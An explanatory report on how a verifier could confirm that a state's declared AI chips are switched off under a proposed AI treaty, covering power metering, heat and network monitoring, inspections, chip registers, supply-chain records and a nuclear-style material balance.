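# Verifying that declared AI chips are idle: why a dark building is not enough, and how location and custody are checked

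## What it means to pledge that AI chips will stay switched off

A pledge to switch off AI chips is a promise by a state or company that certain specialised processors will do no computing, so that nobody can use them to build or run advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers have included such pledges in proposed international agreements on AI, mostly for emergencies or for when milder controls fail. The proposals also provide for inspection by a *verifier*, the state or international body that checks the promise. The *host* is the state or company whose chips the verifier checks.

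The verifier has to confirm that the building is inactive, which it can largely do with electricity meters and heat cameras. It also has to confirm that the chips inside are the ones the host promised to switch off, because a dark building looks the same from outside even if a fifth of its chips are missing.

### Chips, data centres and the scale of training

An AI chip is a processor designed for machine learning arithmetic, chiefly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and people often call them GPUs. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, although newer chips outperform it. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of chips in servers,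 along with the cables that let them work together and the cooling that keeps them from overheating. An H100 server commonly holds eight chips.

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. A site draws more than that per chip because its ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling also need power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement methods, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the total for 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. That is close to the average demand of an American home, so a site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city.

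Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them using large amounts of data. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. At half that rate, one chip would need about 190 years to train DeepSeek-V3, and ten thousand chips would need a week if they shared the work perfectly.

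Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

This need for chips is the main reason proposed agreements target hardware. An AI model also depends on data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those and hide them on a disk. Chips are physical objects that a verifier can count and a supplier can withhold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large clusters are conspicuous and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

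Better algorithms weaken the argument over time. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. Even at a factor of three, a training run that needs 20,000 chips now would need about 2,200 of the same chips in two years. The draft treaty therefore restricts AI research as well as chips.

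### The limits in the draft treaty

Chips differ in speed, so an agreement needs a common unit for counting them. The draft uses the *H100-equivalent*, which is the computing capacity of one H100, or 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Both matter for training, though Scher and colleagues judge that they matter less than raw speed.

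The draft sets its limits on training in FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the host must report the run in advance, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, no approval is necessary.
- For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the first limit allows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling for training. The ceiling from Scher and colleagues is the lowest, and the other three are at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

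A second limit applies to the chips themselves. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the host has declared and opened to monitoring, and the host must register its chips. A cluster with more memory than 16 H100s also counts, whatever its speed. The threshold follows from the training limits. Running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody who stays below the threshold can therefore do small experiments but would find a forbidden training run impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule applies to almost no private individuals.

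### Four conditions that pass for "off"

A chip is *idle* when it does no computation. An idle chip can be in any of several physical conditions, and a pledge that does not name one of them makes disputes likely.

| Condition | State of the chip | What it takes to compute again |
|---|---|---|
| Powered but idle | Has electricity, has no work | A software command |
| Powered off | Has no electricity, remains installed | Restoring the power |
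| Disconnected | Has lost its power or network cables, or has left its rack | Manual work on each server |
| Permanently disabled | Is destroyed or beyond repair | A replacement chip |

An idle chip that is switched on still uses some electricity, as do the fans and processors around it. From outside, a hall of such chips can look like one running a light workload, and the host can put the chips to work within moments. Cutting the power removes that ambiguity and gives the verifier a simple physical fact to monitor, although the host can still restore power quickly.

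"Disconnected" can mean disconnected from power or from the network. An eight-chip server with power but no network cable cannot join a large training run, but it can still run a model by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) distinguishes unplugging a whole data centre from unplugging particular chips or servers. If the whole site is unplugged, a verifier who knows what backup generators it has can probably confirm this from its power draw, perhaps with thermal imaging. Unplugging only particular chips or servers lets the rest of the site keep running, but the verifier then needs cameras or physical inspections, unless the AI chips' power and cooling demands are easy to distinguish from those of the other machines.

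"Disabled" is an even looser term. Some designs would make a chip depend on a digital licence that somebody must renew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such scheme, *Offline Licensing*, which it takes from a report by the research institute RAND. The scheme would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, and a new licence would restore it. Even at 1%, 100,000 H100s would have the combined speed of 1,000 H100s at full performance, more than sixty times the draft's threshold for a cluster that the host must declare.

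Permanent disabling is the only one of the four conditions that removes a chip from the count. Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the agreement's technical body has certified their destruction, and hosts may not destroy chips unsupervised. Without these rules, a host could report 20,000 chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

### Power-off as a fallback

The draft initially lets hosts keep their AI chips on to run existing models, which Scher and colleagues regard as an incentive to join. In return, Article VII subjects the declared sites to continuous monitoring. The permitted methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms inside the chips. The operator may also have to declare what each chip was computing, and the technical body may rerun some of that work to check the declaration.

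Under paragraph 3 of the article, if the technical body concludes that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance against prohibited use, the hardware "must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified". Inspectors on site can verify this, or the body can approve another mechanism. This is the second of the four conditions, so the host keeps its chips intact and installed. Verification has to be ongoing because one visit to a dark hall cannot show whether the chips are still off the following week.

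The draft's paragraph is weaker when the host is the United States or China. The Executive Council initially consists of these two countries, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. On a plain reading, either country could block an order to switch off its own chips.

How often the fallback is needed depends on how well a verifier can monitor running chips. Scher and colleagues think current technology has security holes that would let owners evade remote monitoring, so the realistic choice for now is permanent inspectors on site or a shutdown until better tools exist. They expect secure on-chip monitoring mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Among experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists consider the task impossible. Measurements from outside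 the chip are further along. In the experiments reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter caught most hidden training runs within a day, though the best concealment method evaded detection about one time in seven.

Keeping chips switched off is attractive because the verifier has to see very little. To confirm that a running data centre does only permitted work, the verifier must distinguish training from inference and approved training from forbidden training. For the larger permitted runs, the draft gives the technical body access to the training code, the data and, on request, copies of the model. Companies regard these as trade secrets, and armed forces have stronger reasons to refuse access. When every chip is supposed to be off, the verifier needs no access to code or data, because any substantial computation is a violation whatever its purpose. New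 training methods do not undermine this check either, because they still need electricity, whereas a method that made training look like inference would defeat a workload monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the measure that remains reliable when monitoring and selective power-off leave doubts. An operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Their confidence depends on all chips being in controlled facilities, because cutting the power at one site does not affect chips elsewhere.

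Barnett calls powering off or physically disconnecting the chips a last resort, because the host loses all the economic benefit of running existing models. Scher and Thiergart warn that unplugging an entire data centre would also take down any ordinary computing that hospitals, banks and ministries have in the same halls, so they advise against housing AI chips and other computers together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) presents a full shutdown and a regime that permits some verified workloads as alternatives, with the choice depending on the state of verification technology at the time.

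Powering chips off is easier to accept than destroying them because it is reversible, so a host that later regains permission has lost only time. But a host that abandons the agreement can also restart quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have time to intervene. They still decided against dismantling because they think states can track and monitor chips well enough to keep their benefits.

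### Where governments stand

No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. The steps governments took in late 2026 were much smaller. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global AI rules, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve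 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither the channel nor the principle about military decisions commits either country to declare its chips or switch them off.

### A pledge covering 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has joined an agreement like the draft, and the technical body has ordered a shutdown. The state declares 100,000 H100s, all in one building, and reports that it has cut their power. The site would draw about 100 megawatts in full operation, but the verifier's instruments now show almost no power use.

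The building would be just as dark with 80,000 chips in it as with the declared 100,000, so the verifier must rule out that the other 20,000 are running somewhere else. Those 20,000 chips would be worth about $600 million at 2025 prices and would need about 20 megawatts of power. Under the assumptions behind the 16-chip line, they could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

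## What a dark building proves and what it leaves open

A declared site is a *dark building* when its power use, heat and network traffic are all close to zero, so it shows no sign of significant computing. A verifier can check this with power meters, thermal cameras outside, a monitor on the network connection, and inspectors or sensors inside. These methods differ in what they miss and in the smallest number of running chips they could detect.

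### Metered power

Chips use energy for every operation, so a host cannot run them without supplying electricity. A meter on the supply cable measures that electricity without relying on the host's chips or software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests clamping the meter around an input cable and securing it against tampering. This method would also work at existing sites.

The meter's accuracy is one limit on what the verifier can detect. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the accuracy of common billing meters as 0.1% to 0.5%. When the site draws its full 100 megawatts, a 0.5% error is 500 kilowatts, or about 500 H100s at 1 kilowatt each. A site that should draw almost nothing is easier to check, because the verifier can fit a smaller meter. If lights, ventilation and security equipment still use 1 megawatt, a 0.5% error is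 5 kilowatts, less than one busy eight-chip server uses.

Protection relays, which cut a circuit after a fault, also measure current, but their margin of error depends on the size of the circuit and doesn't shrink when the load falls. Parshall cites an ABB relay with a tolerance of 0.2% of the rated current. On a 100-megawatt connection, that is 200 kilowatts, even when the building is dark.

The residual load is usually a bigger problem than the meter. The verifier sees only the total and has to judge how much of it goes to lights and fans. Parshall assumes that a hidden cluster can escape notice if it uses no more than a fifth of its host's load. By that rule, a residual load of 1 megawatt could hide a 200-kilowatt cluster. Parshall also adds 60% for cooling, which brings an H100 to about 1.6 kilowatts, so about 120 chips could run unnoticed. The rule suits a utility that scans many customers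 from a distance, but inspectors who list every machine still switched on in one building should be able to detect smaller clusters.

A power meter can also detect a cluster when it switches on. Sixteen H100s that start together add about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. Parshall compares that step with the ordinary variation at a substation meter carrying about 1 megawatt. During the day, normal equipment causes jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, which would mask the chips. At night, the step is seven to eight times the noise. A building where almost nothing switches on or off should resemble the night-time case around the clock, but a meter installed after the cluster started running would record no step.

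A meter on one cable cannot measure power that arrives through another. The verifier can look for a second feed with an *energy balance*. The power through an upstream meter should equal the sum of the readings on the meters below it, apart from small losses, so a gap points to an unmetered branch. In measurements from the California Institute of Technology's campus, this method left only 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts of noise, so a 16-chip cluster would stand out even during the day.

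An energy balance misses electricity that doesn't come from the grid. Gas turbines, diesel generators and solar panels on the site could power chips directly, and Parshall's analysis excludes off-grid power. The verifier therefore has to find the site's generators and batteries and either meter or disconnect them.

### Why powered chips are harder to check

Metering is much less effective if the pledge allows chips to stay powered but idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports an average of 72.5 watts for an idle H100, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 watts. At those rates, 100,000 idle chips draw 7 to 10 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, so the building is no longer dark.

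Idle power also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, in several idle states. It drew 62.9 watts before any program had loaded and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. With a 5% allowance for measurement error, the range widens to 41.2 watts. A host could keep its cards in the lowest-power state and use the difference for hidden work.

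Their formula gives an upper limit on that work when the host has declared none. Divide the spare power by the energy per operation and by the card's peak speed:

41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² joules × 312 × 10¹² operations per second) ≈ 0.26

The host could hide operations equal to at most 26% of the card's capacity. That limit uses the 0.51 figure, which is for multiplying zeros, a task that achieves nothing. The lowest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for a working piece of a language model was 2.53 × 10⁻¹² joules, which reduces the limit to about 5%. Across 100,000 such cards, that still equals the capacity of about 5,000. The researchers tested only one model of card and read the energy from its built-in counter, so the result is a rough guide for H100s.

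### Heat seen from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the host must remove from the building. The verifier can therefore look for heat to check whether chips are drawing power from a hidden feed or generator. A generator that burns fuel also gives off heat of its own. The verifier can point thermal cameras at the chillers, cooling towers and exhaust vents, or use thermal images taken from aircraft or satellites.

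The heat signal weakens quickly as fewer chips run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ten thousand H100s need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, a thousand need only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a hall built for 100,000 chips, a hundred running chips would produce a thousandth of the normal heat. Satellites could plausibly detect thousands of running chips in such a building but not a few dozen. Cameras close to the vents would reveal smaller numbers, provided the verifier knows where the warm air leaves.

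Satellite images also have technical limits. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discusses HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that can image heat by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which is fine enough to distinguish parts of a large roof. But it lacks the pair of infrared channels that researchers use to correct for water vapour when they measure absolute sea-surface temperature, and the satellites that have those channels produce much coarser images. For a data centre on land, comparing the same chillers from week to week may matter more than measuring their exact temperature.

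A host could also send the heat into a river or the sea. Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, which has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts, as far as 100 kilometres from the outfall. But that plant releases its water at one point on the surface. A much smaller amount of heat released at depth would spread out before it reached the surface.

### Network traffic

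A monitor on the building's external connection measures how much data enters and leaves. It can catch a host running AI models for users elsewhere, because the users' requests have to enter the building and the models' replies have to leave it. Heavy traffic at a supposedly dark site would call for an explanation.

The absence of network traffic is much weaker evidence. Somebody could bring training data into the building on disks and carry the finished model out the same way. In principle, all 100,000 chips could train a model without using the external connection, so there is no number of active chips that monitoring traffic is sure to detect.

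Training across several sites needs a connection, but a modest one can be enough. In conventional training, the machines exchange updates after every batch of data, but in a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites exchange updates only periodically. Many of Parshall's calculations assume 1 gigabit per second for each site, which some home internet connections provide. Low traffic therefore cannot rule out that a site is contributing to a larger training run, although doing so would still use power and produce heat.

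### Inspectors and sensors inside

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring from the perimeter to give only "some clues" about what a data centre is doing. They think reasonable assurance would also need some of the other methods in their draft. If a building is supposed to be off, inspectors inside can simply check whether circuit breakers are open and cables disconnected, and put a meter on each row of racks. A busy eight-chip server uses about 8 kilowatts and gives off hot air, so inspectors with access to every room could detect a single one.

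In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose more elaborate equipment for monitoring data centres while they are running. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and analogue sensors would record physical quantities such as power. They list predicting how much power a given workload should use among the unsolved problems. A shutdown avoids this problem because the verifier only has to confirm that the sensor works and reads zero.

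*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to operate, so a host could show that they are off by stacking them on a table. This is convincing evidence that the chips are idle, but loose chips are easier to carry out of the building.

The main weakness of inspection is limited access. A locked room could contain servers, and a host could restart machines between visits. Scher and colleagues' draft also allows different treatment for facilities that matter to national security, where foreign inspectors might have less physical access and the verifier would rely more on automated equipment. A military data centre could therefore be harder to check than a commercial one of the same size.

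### Four premises behind one conclusion

With meters on every feed, an inventory of generators and inspectors inside, a verifier can become very confident that the building is dark. But the pledge covers the host's chips, wherever they are. To conclude that none of them is running, the verifier needs four premises:

1. Nothing in this building is running.
2. The declared chips are in this building.
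3. They have been there throughout the period of the pledge.
4. The host has no other chips.

Power, heat and traffic readings can support the claim that no chips are running in the building, but not that all the declared chips are there, since the readings would be the same if 20,000 unpowered chips were missing. Inspectors might notice empty racks, but only if they counted, and filled racks would not prove that the right chips were in them.

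The third premise matters because a host could use 20,000 chips elsewhere for a week and bring them back before the next count. All four premises would appear true on the day of the inspection, even though the host had broken the pledge. To detect this, the inspector would need a record of where the chips had been since the previous count.

For AI verification, Parshall borrows two terms from arms control. *Correctness* means that known chips are doing what the host declared, and *completeness* means that the verifier has accounted for every chip that could train a model. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish between accounting for how known data centres are used and ruling out hidden ones. The second and third premises connect the two tasks, because a chip that leaves a known data centre can become part of a hidden one.

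### Two explanations for the same reading

*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows exactly how little a dark building says about missing chips. In one form, it compares two explanations by their odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Evidence favours an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the other.

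The building could be dark because all 100,000 chips are inside and off, or because 80,000 are inside and off while 20,000 run somewhere else. If a faulty meter would spoil the reading 1% of the time in either case, the probability of a dark reading is 0.99 under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1. A verifier who thought the first explanation nine times as likely as the second before the reading should still think so afterward. Daily readings for a year would not help, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

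The reading rules out a third possibility, that all the chips are in the building and 20,000 of them are running. The running chips would draw about 20 megawatts, far more than lights and fans would use. The table shows how the reading changes the probability of each of the three possibilities, using invented starting probabilities and assuming perfect instruments.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a dark building | Probability after |
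|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 inside, all off | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 100,000 inside, 20,000 of them running | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 80,000 inside and off, 20,000 running elsewhere | 10% | 100% | 11% |

The verifier has good reason to be more confident in the host, whose chance of being honest has risen from 80% to 89%, but all of that gain comes from ruling out cheating inside the building. The probability that 20,000 chips are running elsewhere has also risen slightly, from 10% to 11%, because ruling out one possibility makes each remaining one proportionally more likely. The host is still eight times as likely to be honest as to be running those chips elsewhere, the same ratio as before.

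### What 20,000 missing chips could do

If the unfavourable explanation is true, the host needs little time to exploit it. A large training run might achieve 40% of its chips' peak speed, the share Parshall uses. For 20,000 H100s in the 16-bit format:

20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 126,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

A training run on the missing chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit after 35 hours. The earlier figure of 14 hours was for the faster 8-bit format at 50% of peak speed. In either case, a host could start on a Friday evening and pass the limit before Monday.

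At the same rate, 20,000 chips would take 15 days to reach a higher limit of 10²⁵ operations and four years to reach one of 10²⁷. Using the 8-bit format would halve those times, which agrees with Parshall's estimate that roughly 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two years.

The same calculation shows why small gaps inside the building matter less. The 120 chips that might run undetected within a residual load of 1 megawatt would need about eight months to reach 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have many chances to find them. Restarting the whole site would be far more serious because all 100,000 chips would need only seven hours. The verifier therefore has to monitor the power continuously and respond to an alarm the same day.

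### What a running building would show

A running data centre gives the verifier some evidence that its chips are present. If the host declares work that should occupy all 100,000 chips but only 80,000 are in the building, the site would normally draw about 20 megawatts less than expected, and the host would struggle to finish the work on time. The verifier could compare the site's power draw with the declared work and rerun part of that work to check the results.

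The power reading by itself would be easy to manipulate. The host could switch on electric heaters to replace the missing load. It could also change the chips' power draw by choosing different numbers for them to multiply. Kimpson and colleagues found that this choice alone changed an A100's energy per operation by a factor of about 1.9. In principle, 80,000 chips multiplying numbers that take more energy could draw as much power as 100,000 chips multiplying numbers that take less.

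They tested a related trick with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. The honest run processed numbers that take more energy to compute with. The other run performed the same declared number of operations on numbers that take less, and used the saved energy for hidden work equal to as much as 41% of the card's capacity. For a verifier who can also check the declared number format, their worst-case limit on hidden work is 116% of capacity. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

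The rhythm of the power draw is another clue. In training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for that cycle at the facility's meter. Finding it would suggest that many chips are working together, but other machines can produce a similar cycle, and the paper tests its detector only on simulated data.

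A running chip with suitable security features can also prove its identity by *attestation*, which means signing a message with a secret key stored inside it. It can reply to a timed signal, and the time it takes to reply sets an upper limit on how far it is from the sender. Neither method works on a chip that has no power.

Suppose the verifier thinks a host with only 80,000 chips has a one-in-five chance of producing all the right readings, results and replies, while an honest host would almost certainly produce them. The likelihood ratio is then about 5. If the verifier initially put the probability of missing chips at 10% and considered no other form of cheating, seeing all the right responses would lower it to about 2%. Switching the chips off makes it easy to rule out computing in the building, but it removes much of the evidence that the chips are there. The verifier could recover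 some of that evidence by identifying the chips before the shutdown or briefly powering a sample of them afterwards.

### How the claim can be false in a dark building

Chips can be missing from the building, or from the declaration, in four basic ways. Each calls for a different check.

| Failure | What it could mean for the 100,000 chips | Check that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Never delivered | The supplier shipped 20,000 of them to another site | A count in the building, compared with delivery records |
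| Removed | All were present at the count, but 20,000 left later | Custody measures and repeated location checks |
| Substituted | Broken, older or imitation chips fill 20,000 places | An identity check on the hardware |
| Never declared | The host owns 120,000 and listed only 100,000 | Production and sales records, and a search for undeclared chips |

A host could combine these methods. It might replace 20,000 working chips with broken ones and take the working ones away, so that a simple count would still give 100,000. An identity check would expose the swap, but only if inspectors made the check after the swap or had kept the chips under observation since the previous check.

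Scher and colleagues' draft contains rules against several of these failures. The host's register must list the type, quantity and location of its chips, with serial numbers or other identifiers where they exist. The host must give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch the move, and the body may demand custody records. Inspectors can then compare these records with the chips they find.

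Paperwork alone would be too slow to reveal a transfer of chips. The draft treaty requires an updated register at least every 90 days, and in that time 20,000 chips could perform more than sixty times the computation that the treaty allows for one training run. A host that means to cheat would also not report the transfer.

Chips that the host never declared are the hardest case, because the declared chips could pass every check inside the building. Inspectors would find 100,000 genuine H100s, all switched off and unmoved since the last visit, while another 20,000 ran elsewhere. To find those, the verifier has to look beyond the host's register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data in which 4.5 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide have not been traced to a particular company. The 20,000 hidden chips would be less than half a percent of those untraced chips.

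## Comparing the host's chip register with production and sales records

Before a verifier can tie a dark building to particular chips, the host has to identify those chips. Any 100,000 H100s would match a declaration of "100,000 H100s". If the host's register lists each chip, inspectors can look for those chips later and notice if any are missing or have been replaced. Because the host writes the register, the verifier has to compare it with records that chip factories, sellers and customs services kept for their own purposes.

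### What the register must contain

Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, each state has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit the register. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Article V requires the register to list the type, quantity and location of the chips, their identifiers "where available", and the interconnects (the links that let chips work together).

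The type matters because a host that listed newer chips as H100s would understate its computing capacity. The interconnects help show which chips form a cluster. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to share work. Identifiers let the verifier compare records chip by chip. Without them, the host's list and the supplier's list could both show 100,000 H100s and still describe different chips, so including identifiers only "where available" is a weakness.

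The register also leaves out groups of up to 16 H100s, so a host could in principle split 20,000 chips into 1,250 unregistered groups. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid the rules and requires states to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. Scher and colleagues chose not to require registration of every loose chip because they expect few to remain once states have catalogued the clusters. But if a host claims all its H100s are off, the verifier needs either a list that includes these small groups or a clear statement that the claim excludes them.

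The 120-day deadline gives a dishonest host time to move chips before it submits anything. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative, in which monitoring would begin within the first 10 days at sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and within the following 30 days at sites with more than 10,000. Monitoring of a second site with 20,000 H100s would then have to begin by day 40. They warn that staging could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

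### Following chips from the factory to the buyer

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. A factory prints processors on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Packaging then joins each die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. A server maker installs the finished chips in servers, which go to the buyer, sometimes through a distributor and across a border.

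| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer output | The largest number of chips that a factory could have made | Faulty dies and dies in storage |
| Packaging and memory | How many chips somebody finished | Finished chips that nobody has sold |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which servers | Later removal or resale |
| Sales and distribution | The buyer, date and price | Where the buyer installed the chips |
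| Customs | Shipments across a border | Smuggled or mislabelled goods |

The early stages are the easiest to monitor because few companies are involved. TSMC makes most advanced dies and dominates the packaging method that frontier AI chips use, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. Scher and colleagues say most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support.

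These records can also be checked against one another. An H100 contains one large die and five working stacks of memory, so 20,000 H100s need 100,000 stacks. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of that size, so the same chips need more than 300 wafers even if every die works. A chip company that left 20,000 H100s out of its sales records would also have to explain the missing wafers and memory.

Article VI of the draft would put this checking inside the factories. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and continue through memory production, testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were in a declared facility. Any plant the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

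Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, already attempts a rough public version of this comparison. For the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, it estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported factory capacity, and memory from suppliers' disclosures and market estimates. It then allows for manufacturing delays and for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold. Without those adjustments, accurate records would appear to conflict, because chips from a wafer made in one quarter may not be sold until a later one.

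These public estimates are far too coarse to reveal 20,000 missing chips, which are about 0.1% of the world total. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span roughly a factor of two. Nvidia's figures are the most reliable, but they still rely on reported revenue, outside analysis and occasional company disclosures. To check one host, the verifier would need the suppliers' invoices and serial numbers.

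The customs product codes that World Trade Atlas uses cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, but comparing two countries' records of the same trade can still reveal discrepancies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could also reflect goods that travelled through a third country, since importers and exporters do not always name the same trading partner.

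### Resale, older chips and Chinese production

The supply chain widens after the chips leave the factory. The largest buyers are a handful of technology companies, but Epoch AI also lists dozens of smaller cloud providers, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware. Any of them can resell chips. The first sale may appear in Nvidia's accounts, but a resale may appear only in the records of two small companies, one of which might no longer exist.

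Older chips are hard to account for because nobody was tracking them for a treaty when they were made. Factory monitoring can account for every chip produced after the agreement starts, but it cannot locate those already sold. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and they do not subtract chips that owners have retired. These gaps probably have little effect on the worldwide total because recent chips make up most of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But 20,000 chips bought in 2023 would still be enough for a single host to break the treaty.

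Chinese production makes records from TSMC and a few memory firms a less reliable check. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes much of Huawei's output of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of dies from TSMC. One company could record selling such dies long before another recorded them as finished chips. SemiAnalysis also expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to replace the TSMC dies. If China were the host, the verifier would be relying on records from companies under Chinese jurisdiction.

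Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips also can't be mistaken for H100s if the register records chip types correctly. They still matter because a host could switch off all its H100s and train a forbidden model on Huawei chips instead.

### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors have a standard method for combining such records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, draws up a *material balance* for each part of a nuclear site. It works like a bank statement. Adapted to chips, the formula is:

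opening stock + receipts − shipments − certified destruction = expected closing stock

The inspectors compare the expected closing stock with what they find. Any difference is *material unaccounted for*. At a plant that processes uranium powder, a small difference is normal because scales are imprecise and some powder sticks to the equipment. Sealed fuel assemblies can be counted individually, so the difference should be zero. Chips can also be counted individually, so in principle a verifier with good records should not have to tolerate any difference.

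Each type of chip needs its own balance. A newer Nvidia B200 counts as more than two H100s, so a total in H100-equivalents could match the records even if the host had replaced many H100s with fewer B200s.

For the state that declares 100,000 H100s, the opening stock is simple. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so the verifier can start just before then, when the host had none. Suppose the other records show the following:

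| Entry | H100s |
|---|---:|
| Opening stock | 0 |
| Receipts, according to suppliers | +126,000 |
| Shipments to other owners | −4,000 |
| Certified destruction | −2,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 120,000 |
| Quantity in the host's register | 100,000 |
| Difference | 20,000 |

The material balance gives the verifier a reason to suspect that these 20,000 chips exist, which the power meters did not, and nobody has to enter the building. Confirming that the other 100,000 are there requires a physical count, because the closing figure in the balance comes from the host's own register.

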